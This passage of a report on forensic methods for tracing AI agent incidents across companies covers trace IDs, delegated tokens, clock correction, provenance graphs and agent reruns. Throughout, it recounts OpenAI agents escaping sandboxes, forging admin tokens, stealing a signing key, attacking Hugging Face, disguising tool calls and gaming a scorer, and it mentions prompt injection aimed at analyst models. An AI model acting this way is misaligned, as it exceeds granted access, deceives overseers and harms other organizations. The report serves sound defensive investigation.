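- The trace-flags field is the last two characters. Only one flag has a meaning in this version: `01` means that the sender may have recorded the request, and `00` means that it did not.

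Suppose A's harness sends this header with a request to an ordering service at C. C's software keeps the trace-id, replaces the parent-id with one for its own step, and passes the header on to C's database. OpenTelemetry's *Context propagation*, part of the documentation for a widely used open-source set of monitoring tools, describes the same process. The receiving service opens a span, which is the record of one piece of work, and lists the sender's span as its parent. The tools can also write the trace and span IDs into ordinary log lines. An investigator could search both companies' logs for the trace-id, then use the parent IDs to rebuild the branching sequence of calls.

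Some older products use trace numbers half as long. Under the standard, they should keep the right-hand half of a long number, and fill the left-hand half with zeros when they send a short one on. A search for only the full 32 characters will miss log entries that contain the short form, so it is worth searching for the last 16 as well.

A second header, tracestate, lets each tracing product add its own information as an entry at the left end of a list. The list is an unreliable record of the request's route. Each product can have only one entry, so if a request returns to a product that handled it before, the new entry replaces the old one. The list can hold at most 32 entries. If software has to shorten it, W3C recommends removing entries longer than 128 characters first, then entries from the right-hand end, where those nearest the origin tend to be.

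Companies also don't record every request, because it would cost too much. If A and C each recorded a random 1 percent independently, only one request in 10,000 would be in both companies' records. The flag is supposed to prevent this by letting C record the same requests as A. But C can ignore the flag, and has some reason to, since a stranger could set it on millions of requests and C would have to pay to record them.

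### Why the number stops at the company's boundary

Besides the cost of recording, C has another reason to be suspicious of a trace number from outside, which is that anyone can write any number in the header. W3C warns that an attacker could deliberately reuse trace numbers so that unrelated requests appear to belong together and the monitoring data becomes useless. OpenTelemetry suggests that companies ignore or clean up headers from sources they don't trust. Splunk, a monitoring company, gives its customers firmer advice in *Application instrumentation recommendations*. It advises that services should not accept these values from outside, and that one way to stop them is to drop the headers at the firewall.

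A may not want to send the trace number at all. OpenTelemetry says companies may want to withhold internal trace numbers from outside services because the numbers can reveal something about how a company's systems work. W3C also describes a theoretical risk that a receiving company could use a shared trace-id to link several requests and guess who was behind them. It lets companies start a new trace at the boundary but asks them to do so as seldom as possible, for example only for login requests to or from outsiders.

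Organizations can reduce these risks without losing the link. IBM documents a gateway between agents and their tools that can be set to send outside tool servers the traceparent header but no baggage. Baggage is the tracing tools' name for extra labels, such as a customer or session name. A receiving company could start its own trace and save the incoming number in a separate field marked as unverified. A false number would then do little harm to its monitoring, and investigators could still search for a real one.

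Even this would not have helped in the A-B-C case. A's harness can add a header to requests it makes itself, but here the agent wrote a script that contacted C directly. Unless the script or the tools it used added the header, C received no trace number. C's storage service may have returned its own request number with each reply, but the script printed only the average delivery time, so A's transcript doesn't include those numbers. Trace numbers work best for tool calls that developers planned for, and are usually missing when an agent improvises a route, as OpenAI's agents did.

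### Naming the agent and the person behind it

A trace number identifies a chain of requests but not who is responsible for it. To establish who is responsible, C needs a credential that belongs to one agent run, or at least to one agent.

The simplest arrangement is for A to give each run its own credential and record which run received which. If C reports suspicious use of a credential, A can look up the run. A has to keep these records after the credentials expire, because a complaint may arrive weeks later.

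C still can't tell from a per-run credential whether the agent was working for the purchasing manager or for somebody else. Jones and colleagues distinguish between impersonation and delegation. In impersonation, the agent's token names only the manager, so C can't distinguish the agent's requests from the manager's own. In delegation, the token names both. To get a delegated token, the agent's software sends the login server one token for the manager (the subject) and one for the agent (the actor). If its rules allow it, the server returns a new token naming both. Software that sends only the manager's token can get only an impersonation token.

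Suppose that a run at A has started a subagent, and that C's ordering service accepts tokens from A's login server. The main contents of the subagent's token might look like this:

```
{
  "iss": "https://login.a.example",
  "aud": "https://orders.c.example",
  "sub": "manager@a.example",
  "act": {
    "sub": "run-0417-subagent-2",
    "act": { "sub": "run-0417" }
  }
}
```

The first line names the server that issued the token, the second names the service it is for, and the third names the manager. The outer "act" entry names the subagent making the request, and the inner one names the run that started it. If C logs all of this, an investigator can identify the subagent, its parent and the person who gave the instruction from a single line in C's log. This would prevent investigators from attributing a parent agent's orders to a human user. The run names are only meaningful together with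 the issuer's name, since another company could easily have its own run-0417.

The standard lets C consider only the manager and the current actor when deciding whether to grant access. Earlier actors are included for information, so C has little reason to check them and has only A's assurance that they are correct.

The standard also leaves much unspecified. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, argues that existing specifications have no consistent way to represent an agent acting for a person across token types, or to classify the type of actor. Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, point out that there are no common rules for preserving and checking a chain of actors across token exchanges. They propose six formats, including ones that disclose the whole chain, part of it, or the actor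 alone. If a company hides earlier actors for privacy, investigators won't find them in the next company's log. Both documents are individual proposals that have not become standards.

Signing requests could make an agent's identity harder to steal. An ordinary token works for anyone who has a copy, so an agent that finds one in a log can use it. To sign a request, the agent's software uses its private key to calculate a signature over the important parts, such as the address, the time and the action. C checks the signature with the matching public key and can keep the signature with the log entry. Someone who copied the entry could not use it to sign a different request. A relay could forward the request, but changing the signed parts would make the signature invalid. If A used one private key for all its agents, though, C could trace a request only as far as A.

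Agent identifiers would add a standard label that lets C recognize that the sender is an agent and look up its operator. They would be most useful for agents that follow the rules. In the A-B-C case, the agent used a key belonging to one of C's employees, so C's log would name the employee however good A's identity system was. C could refuse all requests without a valid agent signature, but it also serves human customers and older software, so it would have to limit that rule to a few services.

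### One credential for many runs

A company can lose track of its own agents when their sandboxes share a credential. In OpenAI's research network, many sandboxes logged in to the Artifactory server with the same one. OpenAI had set this up deliberately, and it is convenient for downloading packages, since nobody normally needs to know which run fetched a particular library.

But the agents could also write to the server with this credential, so they did not need to break in to create their first message board. If one agent asked for a file and another replied, the server would have recorded the same login for both. An investigator with only the server's log could tell that some research workload had written each message, but could not tell from the credential which one.

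The June 26 attack made the trail harder to follow. One agent used the shared credential to get a genuine refresh token, which is used to obtain new tokens. It sent this to the server with a forged administrator token. The forged token's signature was invalid, but a flaw caused the server to return a new administrator token with a valid signature. Another agent then used administrator access to create a permanent user account. OpenAI's report lists two such accounts in its events, `karchive7dee-admin` at 20:28 and `minizfe78` at 20:37.

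Those names distinguish the accounts from each other, but they aren't reliable join keys for agents. The agents were sharing credentials on the message board, so agents other than an account's creator may have used it. One agent can also create several accounts. Investigators therefore can't infer how many agents were involved from the 22 administrator accounts that responders removed on July 20.

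On July 13, the agents stole the key the server used to sign its tokens and made their own administrator token. A token made this way looks genuine, but the server never issued it, so there is no issuance record to link it to a run.

OpenAI could still report that different agents had carried out the two steps on June 26, presumably by using the transcripts, which keep each run's tool calls separate. If the server had belonged to another company, that company could not have told the agents apart by their shared credential and would have had to ask OpenAI to search every run that used it.

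OpenAI's report lists insufficient attribution of a model's network actions among the risks that the sandbox controls were meant to address. The company removed the shared credential from new research workloads on July 5 and 6, but its report doesn't mention replacing it with per-run credentials. On July 9, agents obtained anonymous access tokens from the rebuilt server. These tokens were valid for a year and, like the shared credential, didn't identify which run used them.

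### Correcting for different clocks

If there is no shared number or credential, investigators have to rely on time. Two computers' clocks seldom agree exactly, so the first step is to find the difference between them. Mills (2010), in *NTPv4 Specification*, gives the method that computers use when they set their clocks over a network. It needs four times from one exchange of messages. A notes when it sends a request (t1) and when it receives the reply (t4), both on its own clock. C notes when the request arrives (t2) and when it sends the reply (t3), on C's clock. The estimate of how far C's clock is ahead of A's is

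θ = ((t2 − t1) + (t3 − t4)) / 2

Suppose that t1 is 100.000 seconds, t2 is 103.120, t3 is 103.150 and t4 is 100.210. Then

θ = (3.120 + 2.940) / 2 = 3.030 seconds

so C's clock is about three seconds ahead. To convert one of C's times to A's clock, an investigator subtracts 3.030.

The formula assumes that the request and the reply took equally long to travel. They may not have done, and this sets a limit on the error. The total travel time is the time A waited minus the time C spent on the request:

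δ = (t4 − t1) − (t3 − t2) = 0.210 − 0.030 = 0.180 seconds

If the request took the full 0.180 seconds and the reply took no time, the true difference is 2.940 seconds. If the reply took the full 0.180 seconds instead, the true difference is 3.120 seconds. The true difference must be within this range because no message can arrive before it is sent. The estimate of 3.030 seconds can therefore be wrong by at most half the travel time, or 0.090 seconds.

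This limit holds at the moment of the measurement, if the clocks' readings are precise. Afterwards the clocks drift apart. Mills allows for a drift of 15 parts in a million, or about 1.3 seconds a day, so the error could be nearly 1.4 seconds after a day and more than nine seconds after a week. Computers that keep correcting their clocks have smaller errors, but an investigator has to find out whether the machines involved did so. An agent that has full control of a machine could also change its clock.

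Investigators usually arrive too late to send test messages, but they can sometimes get a similar estimate of the difference between two clocks from the logs. Suppose that A's harness recorded the start and end of the agent's script, 40 seconds apart, and that C recorded 500 requests from it over 38 seconds. The requests must all have arrived while the script was running, so the possible values for the difference between the clocks span two seconds. The estimate is more precise when the requests span more of the script's running time. It is valid only if the requests came from that script and C's log includes the first and last of them.

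Time-zone errors are larger than drift but easier to recognize, because they shift every entry in a log by the same amount, usually a whole number of hours. Neither can easily explain the biggest disagreement between the OpenAI and Hugging Face timelines, which differ by seven and a half hours on when the agents first had root access to the Modal customer's sandbox. A clock drifting at 15 parts in a million would need more than 50 years to be off by that much. A time-zone error would have shifted the other entries too, but several of those fit together to within about an hour.

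### Putting events in order without a clock

Even a good correction leaves some events too close together to put in order. *Logical clocks*, course notes from Rutgers University, point out that comparing timestamps from different computers can't show for certain which of two events came first. On a large system, many events will also share a timestamp.

The computer scientist Leslie Lamport found a way to order many events without using the time at all. He defined a relation called "happened before". *Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in Distributed Systems* (2007), a set of lecture slides, gives its three rules:

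1. If one process does two things in sequence, the first happened before the second.
2. Sending a message happened before receiving it.
3. If X happened before Y, and Y happened before Z, then X happened before Z.

If the rules don't order two events, the events are concurrent. They may have happened hours apart, but neither could have influenced the other through the recorded messages.

In the A-B-C case, A's harness starts the script, the script sends a request from B's sandbox, C receives the request and replies, the script receives the reply, and A's harness records the result. The rules fix the order of these events, even if one of the clocks is wrong by a year. The same reasoning applies to the malicious dataset that an agent uploaded to Hugging Face on July 11. The agent had to build the file before uploading it, and Hugging Face's worker could open it only after the upload. The reasoning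 also applies to messages left on a server. If an agent reads a credential on the message board and then uses it, the credential must have been posted before the agent used it.

The rules can't order every pair of events, however. Suppose an employee at C edited the order table shortly before the agent downloaded it. The edit comes before the download in C's log, so it happened before A's harness recorded the result. But the edit is concurrent with the manager's instruction to the agent, because no message connects the two. If it mattered which came first, the investigators would need clocks again.

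They might then find that the raw times are misleading. Suppose A logged the manager's instruction at 100.000 and C logged the edit at 102.900, so the edit appears to come almost three seconds later. Subtracting the 3.030-second difference puts the edit at 99.870 on A's clock, give or take 0.090 seconds. It was therefore over by 99.960 at the latest, before the instruction was logged. If the corrected times had been less than 0.090 seconds apart, the order would have been unknown.

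The first two rules depend on assumptions that can fail. A program doing several things at once may log events out of order. An investigator can apply the rule about messages only after matching each sending entry to its receiving entry, and if a match is wrong, the order will be wrong too. "Happened before" means only that one event could have influenced another, so showing that it did takes further evidence.

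### How likely is a chance match?

Suppose that A's transcript records a single download from C's storage, and C wants to find it in a log that grows by 50 requests a second. The companies measured the difference between their clocks a day earlier, so the error is up to 1.4 seconds in either direction. C's log also keeps only whole seconds, which can add one more. To be safe, C searches a window of four seconds:

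50 requests a second × 4 seconds = 200 candidates

Time alone is clearly not enough. But suppose A can also establish that the download used an unusual version of a client program, which C's log records for every request. Overall, 1 request in 10,000 comes from that version. The number of unrelated requests that C should expect to find with the right time and the right program is

200 × 1/10,000 = 0.02

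A search like this would turn up a false match about once in 50 tries. If C finds exactly one entry that fits, that entry is probably the right one.

The figure of 0.02 applies only to one search of one log. If investigators matched all 17,613 actions in Hugging Face's record this way, they should expect about 350 false matches. False matches also add up if A doesn't know whose storage the agent used and asks 100 companies with similar traffic to search their logs. About two of the 99 uninvolved companies would find a match, and each might reasonably think it was the victim. If the real entry is missing, for example because C had logging switched off for part of the day, any match that turns up is false.

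The calculation also assumes independence, meaning that a request in the four-second window is no more likely to come from the unusual program than a request at any other time, and that one request from that program doesn't make another more likely. Human visitors to a website come fairly close to meeting these conditions, but automated software often doesn't, because a script that sends one request will probably send hundreds more.

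At 50 requests a second, C receives 4.32 million requests a day, and 1 in 10,000 of those is 432. If they arrived evenly, there would be one every 200 seconds. But a single script could send all 432 in two minutes. During that burst, a four-second window would contain about 14 of them, roughly 700 times as many as if the requests had arrived evenly. The script that OpenAI's agents put on Hugging Face's workers, for example, checked for new commands every five seconds. If all 41 of the affected workers had been running it at once, any four-second window would have contained about 33 nearly identical requests.

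Combining several features can make the same mistake worse. Suppose 1 request in 500 comes from B's gateway and 1 in 1,000 uses a certain client program. If the two features are independent, 1 request in 500,000 has both, and C should expect 0.0004 chance matches among its 200 candidates. But if B installs that program in all its sandboxes, nearly all requests that use it may come through B's gateway. If all of them do, 1 request in 1,000 has both features, and C should expect 0.2 chance matches, 500 times as many.

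C can check for this by counting how often the features occur together in its own log around that time, instead of multiplying their separate frequencies. It can also shift all of A's times by a few minutes and search again. Any matches it then finds should be false, so their number is a fair estimate of how many false matches to expect, provided the shifted times still fall in the same busy period. If there are too many, C may have to stop matching single requests and instead use the number of requests and the gaps between them to match the whole burst to one tool call. That is often enough, because A's harness recorded only one command for the whole burst.

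## Working out what caused what

Investigators can match the companies' logs, put the entries in the correct order, and still explain the events wrongly. In the summary that Schneier on Security quotes, Hugging Face inferred that the agents had broken in to steal the solutions to their test. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), two of whom work at METR and one at Redwood Research, had OpenAI's transcripts. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, they concluded that the agents mainly wanted to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI had unintentionally given many of these agents impossible tasks.

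The repair depends on which explanation is right. If agents break in to get answers, a company should keep the answers out of reach. If impossible tasks push agents toward cheating, it should check its tasks before running them. (The second view rests partly on the agents' reasoning traces, which need separate scrutiny.)

One event caused another if the second would not have happened, or would have been less likely, without the first. No log records this directly. Investigators can start by finding everything that could have influenced the damage, then look for evidence of which influences were real. Sometimes they can also run an experiment.

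### Searching backward from the damage

In a provenance graph, the nodes are processes, files, messages and calls, and an arrow from one node to another means the first could have influenced the second. Many later tools build on BackTracker, a 2003 program from the University of Michigan. It recorded each time a program on a Linux computer started another program or read or wrote a file. When an administrator noticed something wrong, such as an altered system file, BackTracker searched the record backward from it.

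The same search works on the A-B-C case if the companies merge their logs. The times below are just positions in the sequence.

| Time | Event | Possible influence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The manager gives the agent its task | manager → agent run |
| 2 | The agent reads a page about C's holiday closures | web page → agent run |
| 3 | The agent reads the public file containing the key | public file → agent run |
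| 4 | The agent writes the script and starts it | agent run → script |
| 5 | The script asks C's storage for the order table | script → storage service |
| 6 | The storage service reads the table | order table → storage service |
| 7 | An employee at C corrects a row | employee → order table |
| 8 | The storage service sends the rows to the sandbox | storage service → copied rows |
| 9 | The agent reads the average that the script printed | script → agent run |

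The algorithm is short:

1. Put the damage in the graph (here, the copied rows) and give it a cutoff, the time by which it had happened (here, 8).
2. Read the log from the last event to the first.
3. If an event's arrow points to something already in the graph, and the event happened by that thing's cutoff, add whatever the arrow comes from. The time of the event becomes the new item's cutoff.
4. Stop at the beginning of the log.

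Event 9 is excluded because it came after the damage. Event 8 adds the storage service to the graph. Event 7, the employee's correction to a row in the order table, is excluded because the table isn't in the graph yet. This is correct, since the service had already read the table by then. Event 6 adds the table, event 5 the script, event 4 the agent run, event 3 the public file, event 2 the holiday page, and event 1 the manager.

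No single company could have done this from its own log. BackTracker had the same limit because it worked on one computer. Its developers noted that linking a message's arrival to its departure would require the sending and receiving computers to cooperate.

On one computer, the method can greatly reduce the number of events to examine. The developers left a machine open as bait, and in one day its log grew to about 1.2 million events. Searching backward from an altered login program left 9,825 of them, and further filtering left 28. Those 28 include one of the researchers running a malicious file the intruder had planted, to see what it would do. The file then replaced the login program. The graph correctly traces the login program back to the intruder, but the path goes through the researcher's decision to run the file. Similarly, the manager is one of the starting points in the A-B-C graph,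 though nobody would blame the download on a question about delivery times.

The graph also leaves out anything that failed to happen. If C had revoked the exposed key, the script would have got nothing, but the graph has no event for C's failure to revoke it. Investigators have to add missing safeguards to the graph themselves.

### When everything seems to depend on everything

The backward search works well for programs that do one job and stop. But C's storage service may run for weeks, and a log of what it reads and sends can't show which request led to which reply. If it handles 500 requests in turn, the last reply could depend on any of the 500, the one before it on any of the first 499, and so on. That makes 125,250 possible links, of which only 500 are real. Researchers call this dependence explosion.

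Ordinary files can also make unrelated events look connected. On the Michigan machine, each command-line session read a history file when it started and wrote to it when it ended, so every session seemed to depend on all the sessions before it. The developers had BackTracker ignore this file and three others like it. That made the graph readable, but an intruder could have broken the trail by hiding something in one of those files. It is safer to search backward from several pieces of damage and keep only what the graphs have in common, which tends to be the way the intruder got in.

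Another remedy is for developers to mark where each unit of work begins and ends inside the program, so that a reply is linked only to its own request. This requires changing the program or analyzing it closely, and it misses influences that pass between units through shared memory. A monitoring tool can instead follow each piece of data as the program copies and transforms it. This is more precise but can slow the program badly, and it may miss cases where a setting changes what the program does without being copied. Analysts can also rank links by how unusual they are and examine the rare ones first, but an intruder who sticks to common operations will rank near the bottom.

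### The same problem in an agent's context window

An agent run behaves like one of these long-running programs. Because the harness resends the whole history, any earlier text in the context window (the text the model can take in at once) may have influenced the next tool call. A run of 300 tool calls has 44,850 possible pairings of a result with a later call. The system prompt and the user's messages could also have influenced every call.

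The usual remedies help less with AI agents. One is to divide a program's activity into units of work, but nobody can do that inside a model that reads everything together. Another is to record only the kinds of event that give an intruder the most control. BackTracker, for example, recorded changes to a file's contents but not changes to the time a file was last opened. In ordinary software, most text could be left out too, because reading it can't make a program steal a database table. But an agent that reads a page about holiday closures could steal one if somebody had hidden an instruction on the page.

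One of BackTracker's standard filters hides files that programs read but nobody changed during the period, because an intruder didn't write them. In the A-B-C case, the filter would do harm by hiding the public file with the key in it.

Subagents can make causes easier to trace, because a subagent given a narrow task sees only what its parent passed on and what it reads itself. Condensing the history leaves less text to examine, but it doesn't help, because the condensed version may depend on everything it replaced.

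*AGENTTRAILS* (Wu, Castelo and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that tries to recover the real links from an ordinary agent log, with no special recording while the agent runs. The program represents tool calls as one kind of node and the things they use or produce as another, and it builds the links in three stages.

It begins with exact matches. The program collects identifying values from each result, such as file names, web addresses and storage numbers. If a later call contains one of those values, the program draws a link. In symbols, it links item *e* from call *j* to call *i* if

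K(*e*) ∩ refs(*i*) ≠ ∅ and *j* < *i*

where K(*e*) is the set of values that identify the item and refs(*i*) is the set of values in the later call. Next, the program looks for looser connections, such as a search term or a column name that appears in both places, and stores them as candidates. A language model then reviews the draft and proposes changes. The program rejects any change that refers to a node that doesn't exist, reverses the order of time or breaks the graph's format.

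The three kinds of link stay distinct in the finished graph, so an investigator can discard the model's suggestions and keep the exact matches. In the A-B-C case, the script contains the same key as the public file. If the program treated the key as an identifying value, it would link the file to the script. It would probably draw no link from the holiday page, because the script contains nothing from it.

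But an exact match can mislead if the agent saw the same value in two places, and there may be no match at all if the agent scrambles or splits its data, as OpenAI's agents did. The biggest gap in matching is influence that leaves no distinctive value. For example, if the system prompt told the agent to use any access it could find, the script may not contain those words.

AgentTrails' accuracy is also unclear. To test it, Wu and colleagues marked 234 links by hand in ten transcripts. They call the early results promising but give no scores, and a full evaluation is still under way. Their demonstrations used physics and genetics tasks, in which the agent had no reason to hide anything. The July agents did have a reason, and Wijk and colleagues found that about 7 percent of the transcripts they evaluated contained tool calls that the agent had set up to run a different command from the one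 they appeared to run. A graph built from the log would be wrong in such cases even if the log recorded the request accurately.

### When part of the evidence is gone

A single missing record can break the path in a provenance graph between the damage and its cause. Intruders delete logs on purpose, and in the A-B-C case, B routinely deletes them along with the sandbox. *HunterAgent* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a way to bridge such gaps.

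HunterAgent uses a language model to suggest the missing step, guided by a collection of known attack techniques. An ordinary program then looks for independent traces of that step in the surviving records. For a network connection, it needs a record with the same two addresses, two port numbers and protocol, at about the right time. If it finds a trace, it marks the step as verified. If not, it gives the step a penalty, which is larger if the step is unlike known attacks or its timing is implausible. HunterAgent abandons a chain when its penalties pass a limit, and reports that there is not enough evidence if no chain survives. The researchers set the limit by removing single links from records of harmless activity and measuring the penalties for putting them back.

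The researchers tested it on four sets of recorded attacks. DARPA TC E3 covers 17 computers and 14 attack scenarios, DARPA OpTC covers 32 computers and 11 scenarios, and ATLAS covers 4 computers and 10 scenarios. The researchers made the fourth set, APT-Eval-Trace, which covers 28 computers and 40 attacks. They removed or falsified records in the three published sets afterward, while the people playing the attackers in APT-Eval-Trace covered their tracks as they went. The main test suppressed 30 percent of the relevant log records.

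The scores are based on precision, the share of reported steps that happened, and recall, the share of real steps that the system reported. F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), so a system needs both to be high to score well. On APT-Eval-Trace, HunterAgent's precision of 91.3 percent and recall of 82.7 percent give an F1 of 86.8. The last column gives the percentage of reported chains on APT-Eval-Trace that contained an impossible step, such as a program running before it existed.

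| System | TC E3 | OpTC | ATLAS | APT-Eval-Trace | Impossible chains (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLEUTH (fixed rules) | 43.5 | 32.7 | 47.5 | 31.2 | 0.0 |
| MAGIC (fixed rules) | 52.1 | 42.1 | 55.6 | 41.4 | 0.4 |
| NODLINK (builds attack stories from live data) | 68.0 | 66.7 | 69.8 | 64.1 | 9.0 |
| KAIROS (learns normal activity) | 69.6 | 68.4 | 71.3 | 66.5 | 14.8 |
| GNN-LinkPredict (predicts missing links) | 56.2 | 54.0 | 57.2 | 52.9 | 36.8 |
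| GPT-4o alone | 20.2 | 18.9 | 22.2 | 18.2 | 92.3 |
| GraphRAG (GPT-4o with retrieved parts of the graph) | 42.9 | 41.5 | 44.1 | 41.0 | 74.1 |
| ReAct (GPT-4o with log-search tools) | 60.4 | 57.7 | 61.2 | 58.1 | 61.5 |
| HunterAgent, with the model checking itself | 71.5 | 69.4 | 72.4 | 70.0 | 28.6 |
| HunterAgent | 87.1 | 85.7 | 84.7 | 86.8 | 6.4 |

On average, HunterAgent beat ReAct by 26.7 points and KAIROS by 17.1. The paper's introduction and conclusion give larger margins, 28.4 and 19.0, which don't match its results. KAIROS and NODLINK were at some disadvantage because they are attack detectors that Zhao and colleagues had to adapt to reconstruct chains. All the systems that use a language model ran on GPT-4o, which dates from May 2024, so the poor scores for a model working alone are out of date.

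The last two rows, which differ only in what checks the suggestions, are the most useful for an investigator. More than a quarter of the language model's chains on APT-Eval-Trace contained something impossible when the model reviewed its own work, compared with about one in sixteen when a program checked them against surviving records.

Removing more records mostly made HunterAgent report less. On the OpTC set, recall fell from 88.4 percent with 10 percent of the records missing to 27.3 percent with 70 percent missing. At that point, 95.7 percent of investigations ended with a finding of insufficient evidence. Precision was still 84.0 percent, which is impressive with so few records left, but about one reported step in six was wrong.

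Planted evidence is a harder problem. When the researchers added forged network records amounting to 5 percent of a day's traffic, precision dropped from 90.4 to 81.7 percent. A forged record can make a false step look verified, yet the researchers describe verified steps as court-admissible evidence. HunterAgent depends on at least one independent source that the intruder hasn't touched. In a case involving several companies, another company's log could be that source. However, the attackers in these tests were not AI agents, and the method hasn't been tested on a case like the one at Hugging Face.

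### Causes that pass from one agent to another

Agents can also influence one another through files and messages. A provenance graph links an agent that wrote a file to any agent that read it afterward, because the first could have influenced the second. On the July message board, where about 1,200 agents left more than 70,000 messages and files, this rule would link almost every agent to almost every other.

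Wijk and colleagues got further by tracing assignments from agent to agent. One agent coordinated much of the work and sent out hundreds of assignments, and the agents that accepted them often passed parts on to others. In a random sample of 30 runs, nine had received an assignment that led back to this coordinator. That is 30 percent, but the sample is small, so the true figure could be from about 15 to 50 percent. Receiving an assignment is also weaker evidence that the coordinator influenced a run than carrying it out would be.

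As the attack gathered pace, more than 90 percent of the 533 agents active on the board quickly joined in. The board may have drawn them in, but they were also similar enough that they might have had the same idea independently. They had the same test, many had the same model, and many had been given an impossible task.

To distinguish influence from coincidence, investigators need to confirm from the transcripts that the second agent read the first agent's message before acting. The evidence of influence is stronger if the second agent repeated something peculiar to the message, such as a misspelling or an arbitrary file name, or if it was doing something else until it read the message. Investigators also need to know what similar agents did without seeing the message.

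The July evidence is good on most of these points. On July 11, an agent posted its reproduction of the trick that made Hugging Face's workers disclose files. Hundreds of agents then dropped other projects and began uploading their own malicious datasets. It is unlikely that so many discovered the trick independently so soon after the post.

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, but the analysis by Wijk and colleagues covers only those that took part in the board at some point, so it has no comparison with agents that didn't. If agents with the same impossible tasks rarely went near Hugging Face when they hadn't found the board, that would be strong evidence that the board had an effect. It still wouldn't be conclusive, because the agents that found the board may have been unusually persistent and more likely to attack anyway. The message times are also reconstructed and may be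 slightly off, so we can't tell from them which of two nearly simultaneous posts came first.

Sometimes the agents leave explicit links between pieces of evidence. The outside investigators at Swarm traces found that agents had used a public link-shortening service to store pieces of code. Each short link led to a page with one piece and the identifier of the next short link. The investigators followed these chains to reassemble more than 80,000 payloads, and Hugging Face confirmed that they matched material from its own investigation. Some payloads were encrypted, and their keys appeared only in other chains.

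A pointer from one link to the next is much better evidence that they are connected than similar code is. It can also help establish the order in which they were created. If the service chose the identifiers, an agent had to create the second link before it could write that link's identifier into the first, so it must have built each chain starting with the last link. The chains don't show which agent built them or whether the finished code ever ran.

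### Rerunning the agent

The most direct way to test a causal claim is to change the supposed cause and see what happens. Suppose a sentence in the public file in the A-B-C case described the key as a demonstration key for anyone to try, and A suspects that this sentence led the agent to use it. A's investigators can restore the run to the moment before the agent read the file. They can then continue the run 100 times with the original sentence and 100 times with a neutral one of about the same length, and compare how often the agent uses the key in each set.

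Suppose the agent uses the key in 62 of 100 runs with the original sentence and in 21 of 100 without it. The difference is 41 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 29 to 53, so the sentence almost certainly affects whether the agent uses the key. At most 21 of every 100 runs would have used the key with or without the sentence, so the sentence was necessary in at least 41 of the 62 runs that used the key when it was present. If the original run was typical, the chance that the agent would have left the key alone without the sentence is at least about two in three, subject to sampling error.

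With only five runs of each kind, bad actions in three runs of one kind and one run of the other would be almost no evidence of a difference. Even if 100 reruns produced no bad actions, the true rate could still be about 3 percent, which would be 36 of 1,200 agents.

If A suspects a line in the system prompt, it has to rerun the task from the beginning, because everything the agent wrote before it read the file may already reflect that line. Investigators can also miss a cause when another cause could have produced the same action. If the system prompt and the public file each encouraged the agent to use the key, removing only one might change nothing, so investigators would need to test the agent with both, with each alone and with neither.

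After the change, the reruns will diverge. Wu and colleagues designed AgentTrails to merge the graphs of several runs and show which steps they share. Merging the reruns would help A see whether the agent found another way in when it didn't use the key.

Ordinary software is much easier to repeat than an agent's run. BackTracker's developers ran their bait machine inside a system that could replay everything the machine did, instruction by instruction. A harness can replay an agent's run in a similar way by feeding back the model's recorded replies, but this only repeats what happened. Hugging Face's "replay" page does less, since it only animates the logged actions. Somebody has to run the model again to learn what the agent would have done under different conditions.

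Rerunning the agent to test a suspected cause may be impossible. The provider may have retired the model, and its replacement may behave differently even under a similar name. The internal OpenAI model behind most of the July activity was never public, so nobody outside OpenAI can run it without the company's help. If the harness didn't save the exact text the model received, investigators can't restore the starting point. If the suspected cause is one message on a board of 1,200 agents, a full test requires rerunning all 1,200 many times.

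Outside services change as well. C will have taken down the public file and replaced the key, and A shouldn't send an agent back into C's real storage anyway. The harness can supply recorded replies up to the point where the investigators make their change. After that, the agent may send requests it didn't send the first time, and somebody has to build a stand-in for C to answer them. If the stand-in is unconvincing, the agent may notice and behave differently.

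### Language models as analysts

This takes a great deal of reading, and Hugging Face gave much of it to language models. The models worked through the whole log to rebuild the timeline, list the credentials the intruder had touched, and separate real damage from decoys.

The staff first tried leading commercial models, which run on their providers' servers. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands and malicious code. A safeguard that checks only the text can't easily distinguish investigating an attack from planning one. So the company used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, on its own computers. This also kept the stolen credentials in the log within the company.

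*China's Zhipu AI model contains hack after OpenAI models go rogue* (Shen, 2026) credits the Zhipu model with containing the attack, but Hugging Face's own disclosure describes the model's role as analysis. Hugging Face didn't treat the refusals as an argument against safeguards. It advised others to prepare for an attack by choosing and testing a model they can run themselves. Four days later, Boudier (2026) published a practical guide, *Be Ready Before the Attack*, on the company's site.

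A language model can produce a fluent account of something that never happened, as the HunterAgent tests show, so investigators need to check its results. Some of its work is easy to check. If a model decodes a scrambled message, it can also write out the decoding steps as a program. An investigator can then run that program on the original data and see whether it gives the same text. Hugging Face's findings also match the payloads that Swarm traces decoded from public links, which is a further check because the two analyses used different sources.

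Each claim about an event should cite the log entries behind it. An ordinary program can confirm that those entries exist, contain the values given in the claim and come in the right order, but not that one event caused another. Causal links a model inferred should therefore stay visibly separate from those the records establish.

People can check a sample of the rest. If investigators picked 200 of the 6,280 clusters in Hugging Face's reconstruction at random and found no mistakes, they could be 95 percent confident that the error rate was below about 1.5 percent, which would still allow for more than 90 faulty clusters. They should also sample the entries the model dismissed as irrelevant, because checking only the finished account won't reveal what it left out. Wijk and colleagues found that their automatic classifier was bad at distinguishing attempts to trick the scorer from attempts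 to tamper with logs, and they merged the two categories.

An attacker's log also contains text that the attacker wrote. An agent could use prompt injection against the investigators by inserting an instruction for any model reading the log to ignore certain commands. The analyzing model should work on a copy and be unable to change the evidence or contact outside services. Running a second model from a different developer on the same entries may catch a successful injection, though the same injection could work on both. Investigators need to keep the model's exact version, their instructions to it and its unedited output with the log so that another organization can repeat the analysis.

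## What agent software should record

Almost every method described so far relies on the agent's own records, and the harness's developers largely decide whether those records exist. Gruber and Hilgert's study of the personal assistant OpenClaw indicates what investigators can expect to find on a computer that ran an agent.

### What OpenClaw leaves on the disk

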